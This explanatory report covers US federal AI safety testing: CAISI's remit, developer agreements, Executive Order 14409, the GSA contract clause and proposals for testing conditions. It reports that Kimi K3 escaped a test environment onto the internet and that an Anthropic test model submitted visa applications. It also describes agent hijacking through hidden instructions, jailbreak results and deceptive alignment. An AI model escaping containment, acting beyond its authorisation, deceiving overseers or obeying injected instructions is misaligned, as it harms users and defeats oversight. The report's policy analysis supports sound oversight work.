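# What Safety Testing Federal AI Contracts Could Require

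## Who tests AI models for the US government, and what is CAISI's remit?

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US government's main tester of commercial AI models. It is a small office within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Commerce's measurement and standards agency. It tests the strongest models, often before their public release, for abilities that could threaten national security, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. Developers provide their models under voluntary agreements, and no federal law requires them to.

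Federal agencies also buy AI from these developers, so even without a licensing law, the government could refuse to buy a model unless the developer first submits it to government testing. A requirement that a company must meet to win or keep a federal contract is called a contract condition. The General Services Administration, which does much of the government's buying, already put a contract clause on large language models into effect on 19 October 2026. It is harder to decide the scope of a testing condition, meaning what the tests cover. A wide scope might catch more dangers, but it would also require more testers and more work from developers.

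### Two changes of name

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute at NIST in 2023, the same year Biden signed a broad executive order on safe AI. Donald Trump rescinded that order on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), but the institute survived. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become CAISI. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* quotes him complaining of "censorship and regulations" used in the name of national security and promising that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The institute's work changed less than the language used to describe it. FedScoop judged at the time that its main role was more or less the same, and NIST (2025) confirmed that the centre would stay at NIST and serve as industry's main point of contact in the government.

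A second renaming followed in the autumn of 2026. Trump told the United Nations on 22 September that American documents would drop the word "artificial". *Super Intelligence Has Arrived!* (Cowing, 2026) quotes him calling "super" the "much more accurate term". A week later he signed an executive order making the change, which the White House announced in a *Fact Sheet* (2026). The order covers official communications, websites and reports but leaves existing laws alone, according to the Free Press Journal's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). NIST last edited its general AI page, now headed *Super intelligence*, the day after the signing. By November, almost certainly because of the order, its page for CAISI was headed *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The testing agreements, the letters from Congress and most writing about the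 centre still use the name CAISI.

### What the remit contains

NIST lists six duties for the centre, now with "SI" in place of "AI". At least the last duty is otherwise almost word for word the same as in the 2025 statement, which Texas Border Business reprinted. CAISI is now to work on international standards with "NIST staff" instead of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory.

CAISI's second listed duty matters most here. It covers making voluntary agreements with developers and outside evaluators, and leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may pose risks to national security. Staff are to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. These qualifiers narrow the job. Because CAISI's lead role covers only unclassified evaluations, other agencies lead on secret test material. "Demonstrable" is not defined, but it seems to mean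 a danger that testers can show in an experiment, rather than one argued for on paper. The three fields follow the words "such as", so the list is open, though how open is disputed.

CAISI also compares the capabilities of American and adversary models and tracks how widely people adopt the foreign ones. It looks for security vulnerabilities and malign influence in adversaries' models, including backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave) and "other covert, malicious behavior". This is the only explicit mention of behaviour in the remit, and it applies to other countries' models.

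CAISI's remaining duties include writing guidelines on the security of AI systems and helping industry draft voluntary standards. It also coordinates evaluations with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies, and represents American interests abroad against foreign regulation that the US government considers burdensome. None of the six duties concerns federal purchasing. CAISI tests what commercial models can do, but others decide whether an agency should buy one.

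### Capability, propensity and version

A few terms recur in every argument about scope, and a car serves to illustrate all of them.

A capability test measures what a model can do when testers push it to do its best. For example, testers might set up a practice network and tell the model to break in. A propensity test measures what a model tends to do when it has a choice. Testers might give it an office task, tell it to stay off the internet, and watch whether it does so even when going online would be quicker.

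Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that a developer adds to stop a model from giving harmful help. Anyone who wants to know what the model could do without them has to remove them first. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples to change its skills or behaviour.

The released model is the version that a developer sells to its customers in general. An agency version is the same model as one federal agency uses it, with any extra training, instructions, tools and data access. For example, a benefits office might connect a model to its claims files and let it draft decisions.

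### The agreements with five developers

CAISI gets access to American models through agreements with five companies. OpenAI and Anthropic signed first, when the centre was still the AI Safety Institute. Those early agreements gave NIST access to major new models before and after public release, but the Congressional Research Service notes that they did not cover other leading developers or provide for public transparency about the testing. On 5 May 2026 NIST announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It had also renegotiated the earlier agreements to fit Lutnick's directives and the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan.

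Under these terms, CAISI can test a model before its public release and continue assessing it afterwards. Early access gives the developer a chance to fix what the testers find, which helps little once millions of people have the model. Access after release matters because users keep finding ways to get more out of a model than its first testers did.

Developers also "frequently" give CAISI models with safeguards reduced or removed. Otherwise, a capability test can mislead. If a model refuses to explain how to attack a power station, the tester learns only that the safeguard worked on that occasion, not what the model knows. "Frequently" implies that some models arrive with their safeguards intact, but NIST does not give a breakdown.

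The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, even though CAISI's remit is to lead unclassified work. An interagency group, the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), links the two. NIST founded it in November 2024 and described it in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. Its first members were the Department of Defense, including the National Security Agency (NSA), the Department of Energy with ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part. The taskforce's subjects go beyond the examples in CAISI's remit to radiological and nuclear security, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities, perhaps because the national laboratories employ many people who understand nuclear weapons, whom a standards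 agency has no reason to employ.

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. NIST gave no breakdown by developer or subject, so the figure could cover about 40 models or a handful tested repeatedly. NIST also did not mention agency versions in its announcement. Representative Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, cites reports that CAISI removed documents about the agreements from public view, so outsiders may now know less about the terms than they did.

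### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), that set up a second channel for testing. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks, 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing models. The NSA's director then decides how high a model must score to count as a "covered frontier model". The order gives the Commerce Department, acting through NIST's director, only a consulting role and does not mention CAISI.

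The same agencies were to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development meets the threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. The partners get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. The 30 days are therefore counted back from the partners' release, which may come some time before the public's. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

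Trump also said he did not want to regulate. The section on frontier models does not authorise a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing a model. A contract condition would be different, because a developer who refused it could still release the model to everyone except the government.

The Congressional Research Service pointed out several gaps a few weeks later. Developers may decline to take part, the agencies may draw the threshold too narrowly, and 30 days may be too short to find the risks. The order did not define a covered frontier model or provide new money. The benchmark also measures only cyber capability, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at biology could fall below the threshold.

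The White House finalized the framework in August but had not released it by 10 September, CBS News (2026) reported. On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 27 other groups, ranging from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the liberal Center for American Progress, wrote to Trump asking for it. They accepted that some portions might need to stay confidential, but argued that the public should know the standards and procedures, and that a framework known only to the largest companies would put smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage. The argument about smaller developers is stronger for contracts. A voluntary scheme can work if only its participants have read the rules, but an agency could hardly hold every bidder to a standard that some of them have never seen.

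A companion memorandum of 5 June, which the Congressional Research Service also describes, came closer to addressing how models behave in use. In it, Trump told the national security agencies to make sure that the AI systems they adopt are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". A cyber benchmark does not measure those qualities.

### The order to stop publishing

A week after the executive order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story, which relied on unnamed sources. The pause came amid worry that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could assist with cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI would continue testing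 internally. Some officials thought the executive order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

Senator Ted Budd (2026), a North Carolina Republican, wrote to Cairncross and Trump's science adviser on 26 June. He supported the NSA's role but asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible", arguing that open findings help other researchers and deter businesses from using unsafe Chinese models.

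The halt was not complete. CAISI's page lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, so CAISI must have finished that work after the order to stop. In July CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute jointly published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to Khanna, they found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. On 24 November NIST issued a draft for public comment, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on how to measure how much more a person can do with a model's help than without it. The Associated Press therefore overstated the halt when it reported on 8 November that the centre had stopped publishing its research, in a story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

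Still, none of these exceptions is a finding on an American developer's model. Two are about Chinese models and one is about method. Even the work on Chinese models seems to have shrunk. Khanna cites reports that CAISI no longer publishes on propaganda and censorship in them, although the AI Action Plan had told it to study that. A contract condition could work without public results, since the buying agency needs only to see the report, but then nobody outside the government could check whether the tests were any good.

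Kimi K3 also shows why the choice of properties to test matters. The joint assessment covered what the model could do and whether its safeguards held. According to Khanna, the same model got out of a test environment and onto the open internet in August, and the researcher who reported this attributed it to the model's readiness to pursue a goal by any means. A score for hacking skill would not have revealed that tendency.

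### CAISI and the Clayton task force

CAISI has had trouble keeping a director. The administration removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, in April 2026, four days after he started. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has filled in since. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told ABC News that CAISI was recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politics could influence CAISI's findings, while others think that closeness to the president might bring the centre, which runs on $10 million a year, more prominence and money. It is too early to tell whether either will happen.

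The White House has also created a "Super Intelligence Force" that sits above these bodies. On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it, as Fortune reported in *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff. Days earlier, AI executives had signed a voluntary accord at the White House under which their companies would largely police themselves.

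The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period that ends in mid-February 2027. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force will commission a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers, and that Michael will build a system through which developers warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting. Two of the report's planned subjects, cybersecurity and biosecurity, are already in CAISI's remit. The third is "model control and accountability", and the task force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Senior officials are now dealing with how models behave, but CAISI, their main testing body, still has a remit that is mostly about what models can do.

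### Three choices of scope

A testing condition in federal contracts has to settle which properties to test, which version of the model to test, and when to test it. The condition could cover only the dangerous capabilities in CAISI's remit, or add propensities such as deceiving a user or ignoring a restriction. It could apply to the released model or to each agency's version. A single test before the first sale is the simplest rule, but developers keep altering their models, so the condition could require a new test after every material change, meaning a change large enough to trigger a duty under the contract.

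These choices multiply the amount of testing. Suppose a developer sells one model to ten agencies, each with its own version, and makes four material changes in a year. Testing the released model once for dangerous capabilities is one job. Testing every agency version after every change, for both capabilities and propensities, is 10 × 4 × 2 = 80 jobs. Many of those jobs would overlap, so 80 overstates the work. But by May 2026, CAISI had completed only a little over 40 evaluations across all developers.

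## What can the government already test under its AI contracts, and what has been proposed?

The government already has a contractual right to test much of the AI it buys. Since 19 October 2026, a standard General Services Administration (GSA) contract clause has let officials run their own tests on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, for almost any property they choose. Officials can also stop using a model at any time. But the clause does not require anyone to test a model, and a company can sell one that no official has tested.

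### How a testing duty gets into a contract

The strictest option is a rule on who may bid, which excludes companies that don't meet it before anyone considers their price. Since November 2025 the Pentagon has been phasing in a rule of this kind for cybersecurity. Companies that handle sensitive defence information must show that they meet a set security level before they can win a contract. An AI equivalent might bar anyone from offering an agency a model that CAISI has not tested.

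On its face, such a rule binds the bidder, who is often not the developer. Agencies buy a lot of software from resellers, who hold the government contract and pass the orders on, or from integrators, who build a system around another company's model. A reseller cannot give CAISI a version of the model without its safeguards because it does not have one. A rule that applies to the model itself avoids this problem. If nobody may sell the government an untested model, the developer has to cooperate or lose sales through resellers and integrators.

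A second route is a standard clause that contracting officers (the officials who sign for the government) must put into every contract of a certain kind. The clause applies after the award, so it suits duties that last as long as the contract. It binds the company that signs, known as the prime contractor. It binds subcontractors only if the prime contractor must copy the terms into its subcontracts, a requirement known as a flowdown.

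An agency can also write a test into a single order. Many federal contracts are umbrella deals under which agencies place orders as they need things. In an order, a veterans' hospital could require that a model's error rate in summarising patient records not exceed a set limit. Such a test can fit the work closely, but it binds only the company that fills the order, and a small agency has little bargaining power. GSA has wavered on how much an order may change its AI clause. The March 2026 draft let the two parties revise key paragraphs order by order, while the June draft required the contracting officer's written authorisation for any adjustment, according to Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), three lawyers at Jenner & Block, in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*.

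### Which contracts the GSA clause covers

The law firm Covington reports that GSA announced the final clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, on 28 September 2026. Most of the clause, titled "Basic Safeguarding of Data within Large Language Model Artificial Intelligence Systems", covers who owns what officials type into a model, whether the company may train on it, and when the company must delete it. The clause also gives the government a right to test, but the testing terms are thin, possibly because the clause is mainly about data protection.

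The clause is a class deviation, meaning GSA has departed from its own purchasing regulation for a whole class of contracts without formal rulemaking first. It serves as policy until GSA withdraws it or, after another round of public comment, writes it into the regulation. New contracts must include it. According to Will's (2026) FedScoop article, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, contracting officers may choose to add it to existing ones. GSA also planned to add it in November to the Multiple Award Schedule, its large catalogue of standing contracts from which any agency can order.

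The clause covers purchases in which a language model is a material feature of the product and government data goes into or comes out of it. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), lists chatbots, generative assistants, agentic systems (models that take actions as well as answer questions) and document or productivity tools with a language model inside. The last group is new, since the June draft left out models embedded in common products such as word processors. A consultancy whose staff use a chatbot to write a report is normally outside the clause, as long as the government does not receive or use the tool.

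GSA's purchasing regulation governs GSA's contracts, which make up a large share of the market but not all of it. GSA says it oversees more than $110 billion in products and services. An agency that orders a model through a GSA contract also gets the right to test it. The Pentagon has its own purchasing rules and does not get that right when it signs directly with a developer.

### The right to test and the right to suspend

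The clause, as Will quotes it, lets the government run "automated assessments" of a language model. Officials can check the model for truthfulness, bias, safety and "unsolicited ideological content", as well as for anything else they decide matters. Nearly all of the named properties concern behaviour. A test of truthfulness checks whether the model answers ordinary questions accurately, and a test of unsolicited ideological content checks whether it volunteers political views. "Safety" could mean either that the model refuses to help with a poison or that it does not know how to make one. The phrase "other factors determined by the Government" leaves little doubt that assessments can cover further properties, because an agency that wanted to find out whether a model deceives its users could name deception as a factor.

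The clause is most specific about which version the government may test and what access it gets. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), a blog post for companies that buy AI, explains that the government may run its benchmarks on the system as the contractor has deployed and configured it for agency users, not just on a separate copy of the released model. The contractor must make best efforts to supply the tools and interfaces for this testing.

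That access has limits. "Best efforts" is weaker than a guarantee. A system in production also has its safeguards switched on, so it is poorly suited to capability tests. The word "automated" is probably another limit. It fits software sending and scoring several thousand questions overnight, but it is a poor description of a team of security experts spending a week trying to get a model to break into a network.

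The clause does not specify who does the testing, since "the Government" could be the contracting agency, GSA, CAISI or a company that one of them hires. It also sets no pass mark for truthfulness and does not define safety, so two agencies could test the same product and reach opposite conclusions, both within their rights. The June draft, which covered procedure in more detail, let officials test without warning, using their own benchmarks, which they did not have to disclose in advance. They had to reveal their methods only if they penalized a contractor for bias. There is a good technical reason for this secrecy, because a company that knows the questions can train its model to answer them, but it also means that a contractor cannot object to a bad benchmark until after it has been penalized.

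The right to suspend is broader, because the government may suspend use of the model at any time. Under the June draft, a suspension lasted only until the contractor had satisfactorily dealt with the performance problem, but the final wording drops that limit. Officials can therefore stop using a model that has not failed a test. The clause also leaves them to decide in each case whether a failed test should end the model's use or block a contract. If the government ends an order because the contractor broke the terms, the contractor may have to pay for decommissioning the system, up to 25% of the order's value.

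Some of the evidence about behaviour would come from the contractor instead of from tests. The contractor must report within seven days of finding that a change has made the model less truthful or weakened its guardrails. For agentic systems, it must also be able to supply a summary of the steps the system recorded, including which sources it consulted and which humans had access. This applies only to the extent that the system keeps such records. Zava quotes the clause's caution that such a summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". But a record of what an agent did on real files can show that it ignored a restriction, which a bank of test questions may never reveal.

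People who argued over the earlier drafts disagree about whether the open list of properties is a strength. GSA removed most references to the "unbiased AI principles" on how models should handle political subjects. It now asks contractors for "reasonable efforts" to make the model accurate, objective and willing to acknowledge uncertainty. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, greeted the change with "Hallelujah" in FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026). Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, accepted that the government should test for bias but did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. She worried that an official could drop a vendor by calling some view ideological. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology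 thought the shorter text left less room for political abuse than the drafts had, but still left some.

McSherry's worry seems right. The clause's catch-all would let an official test for deception next year without new rulemaking, but it would also let an official test for disagreement with the administration. Publishing a standard for each property would reduce the risk of political tests, with little effect on useful ones. GSA could publish what it counts as a failure and still keep the actual questions secret.

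### When the developer is not the seller

The clause binds the prime contractor, which must pass it down to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor a language model processing government data. Under the definition in Wiley Rein's alert, a subcontractor is a firm that supplies goods or services for the contract and itself processes, transmits or handles government data. This follows an argument by the chipmaker Nvidia, whose external affairs chief wrote over the summer that obligations should follow the data, "not the model's authorship".

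If a reseller offers an agency a chatbot that the developer runs on its own servers, officials' questions pass through those servers, so the developer handles government data and the clause's terms should reach it. If an integrator instead runs the same model inside the agency's own cloud account, the developer never sees the questions and, on a plain reading, is not a subcontractor. Pullin and colleagues had noted about the June draft that some AI providers might have no legal relationship with the government and might not even know they were supporting a federal contract.

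This matters a lot for capability tests, because only the developer can supply a version with the safeguards removed, and in the second arrangement the clause does not bind the developer. It hardly matters for tests of truthfulness on the deployed system, since the integrator can give the government access.

### What the Office of Management and Budget asks of agencies

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises federal agencies, issues memos directing how they use and buy AI. The memos bind the agencies but not companies, so they affect developers only through agency contracts.

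OMB's memo M-25-21, from April 2025, covers how agencies use AI. Its strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal or other significant effect on people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must assess its impact and test it in a way that reflects the expected real-world results. The agency must then keep monitoring it. An agency that cannot see the code or the model may test the system by sending it queries and studying the answers. A benefits office whose model drafts claim decisions would probably have to do all this, while an office that uses the same model to summarise meetings would not. Because the requirements depend on use, the memo does not require anyone to test the model in general.

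Under M-25-22, OMB's memo on buying AI, issued the same day, agencies are to write contracts that let them keep evaluating a system's performance and risks for as long as the contract runs. M-26-04, from December 2025, carries out Trump's July 2025 executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, under which agencies may buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It makes a model's behaviour a condition of purchase, but a developer could meet most of its requirements with paperwork, without any official testing the model. Agencies collect the developer's acceptable-use policy, a model card (a summary of the model's training and limits) and a way for users to report bad answers. They are supposed to avoid demanding sensitive technical details such as the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

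OMB can replace its memos without Congress or public comment, so they may not last. In March 2026, GSA's draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), still relied on M-25-22 for its definition of American AI. M-25-21 is a companion to that memo, and OMB would probably keep or replace the two together. In October, Will still described the executive order behind M-26-04 as binding on GSA. This explains why the final clause keeps a duty to supply, on request, documentation and testing methods tied to the principles, even though GSA had cut the list of principles.

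### CAISI's agreement with GSA

On 18 March 2026 CAISI agreed to help GSA with purchasing, which CAISI's remit does not mention. *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (NIST, 2026) announced the agreement, which concerns USAi, a platform GSA offers free to federal agencies. Staff can use it to chat with AI models from different companies, have them write code or summarise documents, and compare them before deciding what to buy. Dashboards track how each agency uses the models.

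CAISI will help GSA and its partner agencies work out how to evaluate "performance, security, and functionality within real-world user workflows". CAISI and GSA will also write guidelines for assessing AI systems before agencies deploy them, and build tools for measuring their performance afterwards. So CAISI would supply the methods and the agencies would run most of the tests. This fits the administration's AI Action Plan, which directs CAISI to publish guidance so that agencies can conduct their own evaluations.

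The agreement's attention to real workflows brings CAISI closer to agency versions than anything in CAISI's remit does. But the agreement gives developers no new duties, and its three named subjects do not include truthfulness, bias or safety. "Functionality" would cover whether a model fills in a form correctly. It might cover whether the model invents a figure when the form has a gap, since that is also a failure to do the job. Only on a generous reading would it cover whether the model hides from its user that it skipped a step.

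Trying a model on USAi before buying it is cheap, and GSA can put the same questions to every model on the shared platform. But these tests also have a practical limit, because they take place before a contractor has built the system with the agency's own files, instructions and permissions. Testing the built system would fall under the GSA clause and depend on whatever staff the agency can find.

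### The proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation

Neither the clause nor the memos make testing a condition of sale. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) proposed such a condition in a letter to Trump on 11 May, six days after NIST announced CAISI's newest agreements with developers. The group's president, Brad Carson, was responding to reports that the administration would screen the strongest models before release.

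Carson's proposal would apply to developers rather than to individual models. It would cover a developer that had spent $100 million or more on computing to train frontier models (the most advanced ones) in the previous 12 months, or a frontier developer with $500 million or more in yearly revenue from AI. To prevent evasion, it would count the spending of affiliated companies together, so a firm that spent $60 million itself and another $50 million through a subsidiary would be covered. Drawing on *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, Carson argues that a threshold based only on the model would soon be out of date, because a system's abilities no longer come from the base model alone. They also come from the computing the system uses and from scaffolding, the software around the model that gives it tools and lets it work in steps.

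The thresholds would spare small companies, as Carson intended. This makes sense for dangers such as help with a biological weapon, because the most capable models come from developers who spend far more than $100 million. It makes less sense for a model's everyday behaviour in an agency. A small contractor could fine-tune a free model to sort disability claims and stay well under both thresholds, but its mistakes could harm claimants as much as the same mistakes by a large developer.

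On subjects, Carson called the administration's focus on cybersecurity warranted and wanted to add, at a minimum, chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive dangers. He then listed areas that officials "should" consider reviewing before they approve a model:

- harmful conduct that a model undertakes on its own
- subverting human oversight, and deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training while holding different goals
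- copying itself and acquiring resources without human help
- carrying out AI research by itself, and high-impact use inside the developer's own company
- manipulation and influence operations

The list mixes capabilities with propensities. Copying itself to another server is a capability, and a tester can order the model to try it. Deceptive alignment is a propensity, because it concerns what the model would do without being told to. Carson put them all in a weaker category than the weapons risks, so an official could adopt his minimum and never test behaviour at all.

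To enforce Carson's proposal, CAISI and NIST would write the evaluation methods, benchmarks and disclosure formats. A developer could hold federal contracts only if it had completed the evaluation before release and received a "greenlight for release". A separate reporting duty under the 1950 Defense Production Act would cover the cyber and weapons dangers. CAISI would have at least an advisory role, and the national laboratories might help. Carson did not settle who would give the green light or what result it would require.

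The approval is for releasing the model publicly and does not establish that it suits a particular agency. The contract is a way to put pressure on the developer, and the test would be much the same if the government never used the product. This is a sensible way to handle a dangerous capability, which threatens people whether or not an agency has bought the model. But Carson's point about scaffolding suggests that a single test before release would miss some of what an agency later builds around the model. He conceded that testing before release was not enough and also proposed incident reporting, citing a case in which unauthorised users got access to Anthropic's Mythos model.

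Carson also wanted safeguards against abuse that are missing from the GSA clause. Reviewers would recuse themselves if their agency was in a lawsuit or contract dispute with the company. The government would keep a public catalogue of methods and findings, leaving out trade secrets and dangerous details. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, could inspect the process. Three weeks later, in Executive Order 14409, Trump chose voluntary early access instead.

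### Proposals in Congress

A tougher proposal does not depend on contracts. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. Under it, the Department of Energy would run an evaluation programme for advanced AI, and a developer that did not take part could not deploy its model. The bill covers the loss of human control over a system as well as weapons. Unlike with a contract condition, a developer could not avoid the test by giving up federal customers. But the bill would need a vote in Congress, while the president can attach conditions to much of federal buying on his own.

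Congress has gone less far in the annual defence authorization acts, which set policy for the Pentagon. The act for fiscal year 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025, required the Pentagon to form a team to write a common framework for assessing the AI models it uses. It also required the Pentagon to develop security requirements for AI contractors and add them to its purchasing rules. Those requirements are mostly about protecting AI systems from theft and tampering. The assessment framework is closer to a testing condition, but it does not by itself bar untested models from competing for contracts.

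### The gap between the contracts and CAISI

The rights in the GSA clause already cover behaviour, while CAISI's remit mentions behaviour only in connection with foreign models. Suppose a benefits office wants to know whether its assistant gives claimants false deadlines. Under the clause, the office can put a thousand questions about deadlines to the live system and suspend the assistant if the answers are bad. No part of CAISI's remit clearly covers that work. The office might also want to know whether the underlying model could help a dishonest employee break into the claims database. CAISI knows how to test for that, and often has the model with its safeguards reduced. The office's contract gives it access only to the working system, which may refuse the test requests.

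The administration could narrow the gap without a new law. CAISI's list of national-security risks is open-ended and the GSA clause allows for "other factors", so lawyers could probably read both documents broadly enough to overlap. GSA could also ask CAISI to write a benchmark for truthfulness under their March agreement. Getting CAISI to share what it learns from developers would be harder, because developers gave it their models under voluntary agreements about national security and might share less if the results went straight to their customers. For now, the clause doesn't say who should run its tests, and they will happen mainly in agencies that have someone who can write a benchmark.

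## Is it enough to test for cyber, biological and chemical dangers?

A narrow testing condition would require any company selling a model to a federal agency to accept testing that five developers already accept voluntarily. Before the sale, CAISI would test whether the released version helps with hacking, biological weapons or chemical weapons, the dangers listed in its remit. The published results suggest that tests like these catch real problems and that the government is well placed to run them. An agency would learn much less from them about how the model will behave in its own offices, which is a serious gap for models that can act by themselves.

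### How a capability test works

Testers first need a version of the model with its safeguards reduced, which can mean switching off the filters around it, weakening the refusals trained into it, or both. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) compared a Chinese model with American ones, running the capability tests with the American developers' filters switched off. The trained refusals stayed in place, so the scores for the American models are, if anything, too low. CAISI's UK counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), has had deeper access. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company gave AISI "helpful-only" versions of its models with certain guardrails removed.

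Experts then write tasks that resemble steps in a real attack. Hacking tasks are the easiest to mark. ExploitBench, built by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 real flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code in web pages. For each flaw, the model must build the most powerful attack it can, and it earns flags for milestones that range from crashing the program to running the model's own code. In CAISI's runs, Anthropic's Mythos Preview captured 57% of the flags, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 41% and GLM-5.2 21%. Tests in biology and chemistry are less direct. No one will let a model guide a volunteer through making a real pathogen, so testers use written questions and computer-based tasks instead.

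Scores also need a baseline of what people can do without the model. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight et al., 2026) compared novices who could use language models with novices who had only the internet, on biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. The novices with models were about four times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9) and beat experts on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores. Models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices weren't getting the most out of the models, and a more skilled user probably would.

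Finally, someone has to decide whether the improvement is dangerous. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends asking what risk the model adds beyond the tools an actor already has. The tester names the harm, the actor and the obstacle that the model removes, then estimates the change in things like speed, scale or required skill. A perfect recipe adds little danger if the actor's main difficulty is buying the ingredients. Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber official quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, wrote that such assessments "are only as good as the threat models behind them" and wanted CAISI to publish what it tests for.

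### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

CAISI's fullest published results are about Chinese models. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

The security results were worse for DeepSeek. CAISI tested for agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model will read, such as an email, and the model follows them instead of its user's. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow the hidden instructions. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. When testers used a common jailbreak (wording that gets a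 model to drop its refusals), the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

CAISI evaluated a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026. DeepSeek reported that it performed about as well as American models that were two months old, but CAISI found that it performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI had chosen its benchmarks before it saw any results, and two of them contained non-public questions. Developers pick which scores to publish, so an agency that relies on their paperwork may buy a weaker or riskier model than it expects.

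CAISI combines the scores using item response theory, a method from school testing. The method gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model succeeds with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI then rescales the abilities so that 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5 should succeed more than nine times in ten on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time.

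CAISI's July assessment of GLM-5.2 shows why testers need to look at safeguards in more than one way. The model refused most of 30 requests that stated a malicious purpose, but it refused none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which ask for a working attack without stating any bad intent. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did. None of the 31 published hijacking attacks that CAISI tried succeeded. Because GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, a determined user can remove its refusals altogether.

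### What testers found in American products

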